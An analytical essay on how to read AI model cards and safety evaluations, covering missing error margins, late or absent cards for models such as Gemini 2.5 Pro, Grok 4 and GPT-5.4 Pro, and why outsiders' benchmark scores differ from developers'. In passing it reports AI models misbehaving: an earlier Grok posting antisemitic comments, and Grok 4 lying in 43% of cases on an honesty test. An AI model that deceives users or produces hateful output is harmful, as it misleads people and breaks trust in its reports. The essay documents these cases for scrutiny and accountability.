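But OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks the one right answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a version in which the model has to find all the right answers without knowing how many there are. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling, so a better model could not score higher. OpenAI did disclose the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. Even so, a reader who saw only the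 two scores of 59% would have missed the nine-point improvement on the harder version.

Reed and colleagues' comparison covers several of the other things a reader would want to know about that 59%.

| What a reader needs | In the o3 report? |
|---|---|
| Format of the questions | Yes, one answer from a list |
| Human score for comparison | Yes |
| Margin of error | No |
| Sample question and answer | No |
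| Prompts, tools and settings in full | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion about risk | No, though OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally |

A threshold is more informative if the developer sets it before testing, because a developer who picks it afterwards can always put it just above the score. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer states beforehand that a score below 60% will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. If OpenAI had set that threshold for its virology test, o3 would have scored one point below it, and readers would have wanted to know the margin of error.

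Before quoting the figure, a reader should also check how many questions the model answered, which version of the model OpenAI tested, and whether its safeguards were on.

The margin of error depends largely on the number of questions. If each question counts equally and the model answers each one once, the 95% margin for a score of 59% is about 10 percentage points either way on 100 questions and about 5 on 400. On a test as small as Anthropic's set of 33, the margin would be about 17 points, and each question would be worth three points. To be reasonably sure that a gap between two models' scores of 44% and 35% wasn't luck, a test would need about 225 questions, or fewer if the models tended to fail on the same ones.

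The version tested matters because developers often test a model while still training it. An early snapshot may be weaker than the version customers get, so the card could understate what the released model can do. STREAM therefore requires a developer that tested only an earlier version to estimate how much it differed from the final one.

Safeguards can lower a model's score without reducing its ability. A model that refuses half the questions in a bioweapons test will score badly, but someone who gets past the refusals will find it more capable than its score suggests. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards. In OpenAI's card for o1, however, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the extra training used to stop the other version from refusing had also damaged its abilities.

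The o3 report dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's cards have become longer since then. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that model reports were getting more detailed over time. But these questions still apply to new cards, and any reader can go through them in about an hour.

### Scores from language models

Reading cards by hand is slow. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used language models instead and scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total.

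Their scheme has 8 sections and 23 subsections, based on the EU's AI Act and the Stanford index. Unlike the index, it gives some topics more weight than others. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the total and "critical risk" for another 20%. Each section's completeness score is a consensus of ratings that several language models produce from the public documents. Across the 50 models, the documentation lost the most points on tests of deception, hallucination and child safety.

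Mamirov and colleagues also looked at how cards are organised, using the documents for five frontier models and 100 cards from Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different labels, which helps to explain why comparing cards is tedious.

The results need some caution because scores like these depend heavily on the choice of questions and weights. The Atlas puts xAI at about 80%, along with Anthropic and Microsoft, but four days before it came out, the Stanford team had announced a score of 14 out of 100 for xAI. Different model versions may partly explain the gap, since the Atlas covered Grok 4.1 and the Stanford index covered the older Grok 3. The index also has many more questions about data and computing, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing.

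Language models can also mistake a section with the right heading for a useful disclosure. Wan and colleagues tried using an AI agent to help research the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. For an average of 13 indicators per company, it found relevant information that people had overlooked, but for 8 it missed information that people had found. It also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove. Having several models agree on a score, as in the Atlas, should reduce random errors, but not errors that all the models tend to make.

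### Hazardous and confidential details

Developers have good reasons to leave some things out. A sample question from a bioweapons test could teach somebody about bioweapons, and a full description of how testers got the best performance out of a model might help an attacker do the same. Published test questions may also end up in the next model's training data.

STREAM gives developers two ways to handle details that are too dangerous to publish. A developer can black out the dangerous parts of a sample question and leave enough for readers to see how hard it is. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They remove the laboratory steps and the pathogen's name, but keep the structure of the task, the approximate length of the missing passages and a note that the question is of average difficulty. When blacking out isn't enough, the developer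 can give the details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The developer then gets the same credit as if it had published the details.

This arrangement is sensible, but readers have to trust the independent party instead of the developer. That party needs enough time and information to check the details, and must be free to say that something is wrong. Other researchers still can't look for mistakes it missed.

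Secrecy explains only some of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found. Publishing a margin of error or the average score of human experts isn't dangerous. A developer could have supplied some details by copying a sentence from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Even if leaked test questions are a concern, publishing one example does very little harm.

Anthropic explains 27 of the 100 indicators in its index report by saying that the information is proprietary. Google argued more specifically that disclosing computing power, model size, and details of the architecture and data could help competitors and "bad actors" work out its methods. That is a plausible reason to withhold details of how a model is built, but it doesn't explain why readers can't know how many times Google ran a virology test. Both companies also described their protections against theft of the model weights, which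 one might have expected to be among their most sensitive subjects.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) takes a more relaxed approach to missing information. An Evaluation Card is a page in a public database, rather than a form for developers to fill in. The database collects test results from leaderboards, developers and outside testers, and marks what is missing from each one. A reader can see whether there is enough information to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether others got a different score. Specialists can view the missing settings one by one, while other readers see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

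Reuel and colleagues don't give grades or penalize developers for omissions. A company with a good reason to keep a detail secret can leave it out, and readers will see that it is missing. But an empty field looks much the same whether the company withheld the information for safety, withheld it to protect its business, or never thought to include it. With STREAM's statement from an independent party, readers would at least know which of these it was.

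The database had about 102,000 results when Reuel and colleagues described it in June 2026. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure that they checked, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. They also looked at 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

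The 96.5% figure may make developers look worse than they are, because a setting disclosed deep in a long PDF may be missing from the database. Comparisons between scores are less affected by this problem. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the 5% that Reuel and colleagues treat as a warning sign. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the database.

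## What happens when the card is late, missing or covers a different model?

A reader can look for margins of error and human baselines only if the developer has published a card for the model people are using. Google, OpenAI and xAI had no such card ready on release day in four launches between March 2025 and March 2026.

| Model | Released | Document | Developer's explanation | What outsiders could do meanwhile |
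|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Model card on 16 April 2025 | The card was "forthcoming" and the model was still a preview | Use the preview, with some limits, and run their own tests |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No card of its own | It was "not a frontier model" | Test it through the API from the first day |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Model card some time between 17 July and 20 August 2025 | None | Test it and report odd behaviour |
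| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, same day | For similar models, OpenAI treated the base model's results as "strong proxies" | Test it through the API, at a high price |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model so far, without a card. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a card would follow, according to Nolan and Kahn's *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). Fortune also asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, but Google didn't answer. It had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

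The newsletter Transformer complained that without a card, outsiders had no idea whether Google had done any safety evaluations. People could use the model and run benchmarks on it, but they could not learn from this what Google had checked beforehand.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out 22 days after the model's launch. It is seven pages long and has a full table comparing the model's capability scores with those of rival models. The safety results take up five lines, and each gives only the change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. On text prompts, for example, the rate of policy violations fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google didn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell whether violations almost disappeared, as they would have from a starting rate of 4%, or mostly remained, as they would have from 40%.

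Google listed tests for dangerous capabilities among its evaluations but gave no results, and said a separate report on them was "coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that Google might not have finished its safety testing before it released the model, or might have decided to hold back the results until the model was available to all its users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Unfinished testing would be much worse, but nobody outside Google could tell which explanation was right.

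Google denied that it had broken its public commitments and said it would publish a fuller technical report once the model was no longer a preview. The preview label is a weak excuse for the delay, because a harmful answer does the same harm whether or not the model is a preview, and Google was already making this one widely available to American college students.

Google published the missing chemical and biological test scores later that spring, in the report that Reed and colleagues assessed against the STREAM standard. It also revised the card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the latest revision to 27 June, three months after the launch.

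### GPT-4.1

OpenAI never promised a card for GPT-4.1. Kahn and Nolan reported OpenAI's explanation that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, scored higher than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a system card two days after GPT-4.1.

The o3 card can reasonably be treated as a rough upper limit for GPT-4.1, because if a stronger model can't give someone dangerous help with a virus, a weaker one probably can't either. But o3 is stronger in the sense that it scores higher on many benchmarks, and the two models might rank differently on a particular dangerous task. GPT-4.1 was also better than older OpenAI models in some ways. It could take in about a million tokens at once and beat GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks, as Willison noted in *GPT-4.1* (2025). In OpenAI's own comparison, paid graders preferred its websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

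The argument also doesn't cover behaviour. A less capable model can be easier to jailbreak or more likely to flatter its users, and the card for a different model is little help in judging either.

Anyone with an account could still test GPT-4.1's refusals, because OpenAI sold the model through its API from the first day. Outsiders could not test a version without safeguards or see OpenAI's own results. Although the model was supposedly not important enough for a card, OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026 and made no change to the API at that time.

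### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July 2025. The day before, an earlier Grok had posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk and his team didn't mention this in their hour-long demonstration, according to Axios's *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) says the company didn't reply when Fortune asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes a similar complaint from Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who added that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety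 training. Both men work for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but they asked only for information that their own employers usually publish.

Users quickly found problems themselves. On launch day, they noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's statements before giving an opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes how the model replied "Hitler" when users asked for its surname. xAI explained that the model had no surname, searched the web for one, and found a meme about the earlier incident. xAI changed the prompts and published the changes.

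This is the best case for relying on public testing, since thousands of people trying odd questions can find behavior that a planned evaluation would miss. But they found it only after the model was on sale. They were also poorly placed to test Grok 4's knowledge of how to make biological weapons, because that takes specialist questions and, ideally, a version that doesn't refuse to answer them.

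xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) eventually supplied those results. It bears the words "Last updated: August 20, 2025" and no date of first publication. Fortune had found no card on 17 July, so xAI was between eight days and six weeks late.

xAI called biology its area of highest concern. With safeguards removed, the version of Grok 4 in xAI's consumer apps got 71% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts got 22%. xAI had put filters on biological and chemical requests in all its products, but the card doesn't give the date it switched them on. A reader still can't tell whether people had access to that knowledge without filters on 9 July.

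The other safety results have a similar problem. xAI tested the versions "now available to our customers", which included a system prompt (standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation). According to xAI, these instructions greatly reduced harmful answers and lying. Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's main refusal test, though it still lied in 43% of cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Those figures describe Grok 4 in August, after xAI had changed its prompts at least once, so they are poor evidence of how it behaved in its first week.

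xAI has since become clearer about versions. Its card for Grok 4.6 specifies that the results come from the final snapshot that customers use, unless it notes otherwise.

### GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day in March 2026. Pro is slower and much more expensive, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* lists it as available through the API and to Pro and Enterprise subscribers. OpenAI also published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that day, but critics soon pointed out that it covered only Thinking. They found no public safety tests of Pro, which they thought was probably the best system in the world for some biological research and hacking tasks.

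They had noticed the pattern by accident. While testing models on a set of biology research tasks, they ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, spent $6,000, and got surprisingly high scores. When they looked for OpenAI's figures to compare, they found none. They estimate that GPT-5.2 Pro was the best available model on risky biology tasks for about two months, from December 2025 until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

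The critics later corrected part of their account. Other people had raised the same objection before, and the practice went back at least to o3-pro in 2025. Pro was also probably the Thinking model with extra software that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel and picks the best answer, rather than a separate model. OpenAI had said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, and had referred readers to the o3 card.

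The correction weakens the charge that OpenAI released an unexamined model, but it doesn't answer the argument about computation. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. The real gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and the software has to recognise the right answer. Still, a model that fails a dangerous task on most single attempts could do it fairly reliably with enough computation. OpenAI accepts the general point in the card, describing its results as a lower bound that longer runs or different software around the model could exceed.

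The critics thought GPT-5.4 Pro was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI filters dangerous requests. But they worried that people tracking the risks of AI would be working from scores that were too low. They proposed that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation run quick safety tests on such models after release, and expected cost to be the main obstacle.

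### Does a variant need its own tests?

OpenAI says that results for the base model are good enough for Pro in most cases, mainly because the two have the same weights. It said this about GPT-5 in 2025 and again in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 launch. The reasoning is that if OpenAI has shown a model is safe even when a skilled attacker builds software around it, OpenAI's own software shouldn't make it unsafe.

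OpenAI scored some of the GPT-5.4 Thinking tests generously enough to support conclusions about Pro. It counted a hacking puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts worked, and a simulated network attack as a pass if any of 16 did. That is like giving the model a perfect judge to pick its best attempt, which Pro doesn't have. But OpenAI scored single attempts on CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, so readers can learn less about Pro from that result.

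Readers can check the position against numbers in the GPT-5.5 card, because OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately where it thought the extra computation might matter.

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons (expert baseline 80%) | Below 80% | Below 80% | 81.67% |
| General biochemistry | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% |

On biochemistry, Pro scored about seven points higher than GPT-5.5, a gain five times as large as GPT-5.5's over GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anyone who used GPT-5.5's score to estimate Pro's would have missed most of the improvement over GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had decided beforehand to investigate further if the score rose by 30%. It measured this in percentage points, so Pro's gain of 8.29 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking was far below the threshold. Relative to the older model's score, the gain was 27%, which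 would have been close to the threshold.

The first result is less impressive than it looks. A score of 81.67% matches 49 right answers out of 60, and a test of that size has a margin of error of about ten points, so Pro may not be better than the experts, nor GPT-5.5 worse. Even so, OpenAI's chart showed only the models below the baseline. The one above it appears in a sentence underneath, marked "not pictured".

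None of this changed OpenAI's safeguards, because it was already treating GPT-5.5 as a high biological risk. This is the strongest argument for using the base model's results, since a few extra points don't affect any decision when a model is well past one threshold and far from the next. They might if the model is just below a threshold, and OpenAI ran biology tests on GPT-5's Pro version because the base model was close to one.

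Results in xAI's Grok 4 card also suggest that the same model can score differently in different products. Grok 4 got 60% on the virology test through the API and 71% in the consumer apps. xAI doesn't explain the difference. On another biology test, the API version scored three points higher, so neither version was consistently better. The card doesn't mention Grok 4 Heavy, which, like OpenAI's Pro versions, works on a problem several times in parallel.

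A variant doesn't always need a full assessment, but it does need enough testing to show whether the base model's results still apply. When o3-pro came out without a card, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, said that if the company had skipped a full assessment because the results were unlikely to differ much, it should just say so. OpenAI gave that explanation for GPT-5.5 Pro in two sentences.

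A developer can instead give a variant its own card or cover several models by name in one card. Google DeepMind has a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, its own version with extra computation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models and gives a risk classification for each. A variant with changed weights needs more caution than one that only uses more computation. Bankston raised this concern about Google's plan to publish one full report per model family, because a version fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original.

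### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did the reverse with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, publishing a long system card but giving only selected organisations access to the model. Most outsiders could read about the model but not test it, although the UK AI Security Institute did test it.

For most researchers, the card was almost the only evidence. They could criticise Anthropic's methods, but they couldn't rerun a benchmark or try a jailbreak, and there was no large group of users to discover problems like the one with Grok's surname. With Grok 4 in July 2025, researchers could do all of that, but they didn't know what xAI had found in its own tests. Neither a long card nor access to the model can replace the other, because a card reports the developer's tests and access lets outsiders run their own.

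Restricted access is easier to justify than a missing card, however. Keeping a model that is unusually good at hacking from the public is itself a safeguard, whereas withholding test results usually protects nobody. The restriction also gave outsiders about two months to read about the risks and object before Anthropic opened a model of the Mythos class to everyone on 9 June. They had no such chance with the other four models. But the public version was a different model with its own safeguards, so the April card could only partly prepare them for it.

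### What a late card can repair

For some purposes, a card that arrives three weeks late is nearly as useful as one that arrives on time. Researchers can still compare its results with those of later models and find weak methods, as Reed and colleagues did with Google's report. Businesses can still use it to choose a model or, if they have already chosen one, to decide which extra filters to add.

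A card published three weeks after a model's release can't help the people who used the model in the meantime. It also can't reliably describe what they used if the developer changed the model or its prompts during those weeks. Outsiders can't check the July version of Grok 4 against the August card unless xAI has kept that version available.

A late card also can't inform the decision to release. Even a card published on release day comes too late for outsiders to influence that decision, but a release-day deadline, which some laws now impose, means the developer must have some results by then. Without that deadline, the developer can release the model first and finish testing afterwards, as Bankston suspected Google of doing.

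Test dates would settle much of that doubt, even in a late card. OpenAI reports that SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before the card came out. Google wrote only that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro "prior to release".

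## Can outsiders reproduce a developer's benchmark scores?

An outsider can rerun a benchmark if its questions are public and the developer still offers the model snapshot that was tested. Some outsiders have gotten scores within a point or two of the developer's figure, while others have gotten less than half of it. Two testers can run quite different tests under the same name, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone cheated.

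### How a tester produces a score

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each, is among the simplest benchmarks to run. The tester picks a snapshot of the model, writes a prompt to accompany each question, and sets the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For many models, the tester also chooses the reasoning effort, which is how long the model works on a problem before answering. A program then sends the questions, looks for an answer letter in each reply, and counts the correct answers.

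In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, compared four public programs for running the GPQA Diamond benchmark. All four used different prompts, even the two from OpenAI, but this mattered little. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on so few questions.

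A strict marking rule can distort scores more. Three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. They had often failed to write "Answer:" followed by a letter, and the program gave those responses no credit. Other benchmarks use a second language model to mark answers, and the choice of that model can also change the score.

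Scores differ much more on agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor. The harness determines which tools the model has and what information it keeps from earlier steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, Epoch found that changing only the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The harness also affects scores on tests of computer use, such as OSWorld 2.0.

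Some of the differences have technical causes. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model's scores on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to the model. In Epoch's tests of gpt-oss, one hosting service never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the model did equally well at low, medium and high effort. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic noticed that a brief spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. It then repeated the benchmark under six resource settings.

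Testers also leave tasks out. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, traces how developers' methods changed from one launch to the next. According to the essay, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems with three tools, then tested Claude 4 on all 500 without one of those tools. It averaged 25 trials for Opus 4.6 and went back to 5 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 problems because it had trouble running the other 23.

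The missing problems probably matter less than the harness. A model that solves 334 of 477 problems scores 70%. On the full set of 500, it would score 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 71.4% if it solved them all. That difference could reverse a close ranking, but it couldn't make a mediocre model a leading one.

Many of these changes have innocent explanations. The essay describes a hypothetical team that plans ten trials, loses three to technical faults just before a launch, and reports an average of five because everyone else is ready to release the model. An outsider can't copy that decision without knowing about it, and the records are poor. In Reuel and colleagues' database, no entry for an agentic benchmark included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

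### Luck and repeated attempts

A score also depends partly on which questions are in the test. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 questions and 60% correct, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or about 2.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice as far, 4.8 points either way, so an outsider who gets 57% has not contradicted a developer who reported 60%.

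The formula treats the 400 tasks as a random sample from all the tasks the test might have included. Scores from repeated runs on the same 400 tasks usually vary less than the formula predicts, because the same tasks are hard each time. A five-point gap between two runs on identical tasks is therefore less likely to be due to chance than the formula implies, and the settings are the first thing to check.

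Some benchmarks are so small that a single question noticeably changes the score. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, and Epoch AI has made two of them public and normally reports scores on the other 41. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch post. OpenAI first reported 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Tier 4, then 78%, then 83%. Those percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41. With so few problems, the 95% interval around 83% extends more than 11 points either way, so all three scores are compatible with the same ability.

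The number of attempts can change a score far more than luck does. If a model solves a task in 30% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in four is 1 − (0.7)⁴, or about 76%. A developer could accurately report either figure. A developer can also score the model's most common answer from many attempts, as OpenAI did on the AIME mathematics competition with 64 attempts for o1 and 8 for o3.

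Real attempts aren't independent, so extra ones usually help less than independent ones would. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs by various models on 290 problems. Together, the runs solved 165 problems, or 57%. If each run had had an independent 10% chance of solving each problem, they would have solved practically all of them.

### o3 on FrontierMath

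In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch compiled. Fortune (2025) reported that other leading models had scored less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and within days Epoch tested the public version and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* presented this gap as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely.

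The two organisations ran different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of Epoch's 290. Epoch could only guess because it had no part in OpenAI's runs.

The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public o3 for cost and usefulness after the December demonstration, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs puzzle benchmarks, also found that the public o3 did much worse on its tests than the December preview.

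Luck would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points between scores on sets of 180 and 290 problems, and this gap was fifteen points. The choice of problems doesn't seem to fully explain it either. A score of 25% on the earlier set means about 45 correct answers. If Epoch's 290 problems included all of the earlier 180, a model that solved those 45 and none of the new ones would still have scored 15.5%, above the roughly 10% Epoch measured. The rest of the gap presumably came from the model, the harness and the computing time, and outsiders could not separate their effects because they never had the December version.

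A similar gap appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported o3-mini solving over 32% of the problems on the first attempt with a Python tool, while it solved 11% in Epoch's harness. This makes it less likely that changes to o3 explain the whole gap in its scores.

OpenAI and Epoch AI had also kept quiet about a conflict of interest. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and the public learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's record. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admitted that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had all the questions and solutions except the solutions to a planned holdout of 50. Epoch was still finalising that holdout after the o3 announcement. Its contract required OpenAI's permission before it could name the company publicly, but Epoch could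 have told the contributing mathematicians, many of whom didn't know, that the sponsor was an AI company.

Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI did. But a company can benefit from having the problems without training on them. Its engineers can try several harnesses and announce the score from the one that gets the most answers right. An outsider who runs the public model once can't compare harnesses this way.

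In June 2026 Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so OpenAI's 25% score and Epoch's 10% score both came from a partly faulty test.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised its second place on LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. The model on the site was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one developers could download. Meta admitted this, according to the trade-press article *Nobody's Perfect*. LMArena responded that Meta had not interpreted the site's rules as LMArena expected, and then added the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd.

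In this case an outsider could run the test correctly and still fail to reproduce the result, because the votes, though real and collected by LMArena itself, were for a different model.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, argued that the site favoured large companies. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before the Llama 4 launch. A company could test several variants privately, release only its favourite, and never publish the other scores. LMArena replied that every developer was free to submit more models, and that it made no sense to list scores for models the public couldn't use.

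LMArena's reply doesn't deal with the statistics very well. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had some random error, the highest-scoring one would on average appear about two standard errors better than it was. New votes after the launch would gradually remove that luck, but not the advantage of having tried 27 styles of answer on voters and kept the one they liked most, a preference that may have little to do with whether the answers are correct.

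Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that it had "fudged" the results. Yet at least one of Maverick's scores held up. Meta claimed 69.8% on GPQA Diamond and Epoch got 67%, a difference of one standard error.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* appeared on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, and gave results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, which preserve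 the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress older material.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
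| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort, and the adapter run cost less.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI said it used the same settings in its own products.

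ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies and thinks a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter result is the better guide to what Astra can do in a well-built product, since few customers would choose to delete a model's reasoning after every move. Comparing Astra with an older or rival model requires scores for both from the same harness.

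After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison and admits that TNW's launch coverage made the same mistake. The improvement of about 55 points is still very large. ARC Prize called the results a milestone but did not claim that Astra was human-level AI.

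Forlini found that OpenAI also raised Astra's headline score before publication, from 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists to 99.9% in the launch post. ARC Prize's results suggest that the two figures come from different effort settings, because Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI states in the post that it reports the highest score at any effort setting. Picking the best of six runs adds a little luck to the result, though here it makes a difference of about one point.

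Other developers' models can gain just as much from a different harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's list. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the same model completed every level with Strands' own open-source harness. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's runs of Astra, because Strands was advertising a product and presumably used the public games, since ARC Prize doesn't hand out the hidden ones. Still, anyone with the money can try to reproduce the result.

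### Eight scores that mostly held up

Epoch AI checked whether developers' scores on GPQA Diamond are usually inflated, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
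| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences between the published scores and Epoch's was statistically significant. Mistral's published score came from an outside tester whose result the company had endorsed, and the other seven came from the developers. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, and the seven together averaged a little over one point higher. That could be chance, or developers could be choosing slightly favourable settings. Epoch's test would not have caught a small exaggeration, since OpenAI could have added three points to GPT-5's true score without producing a significant difference.

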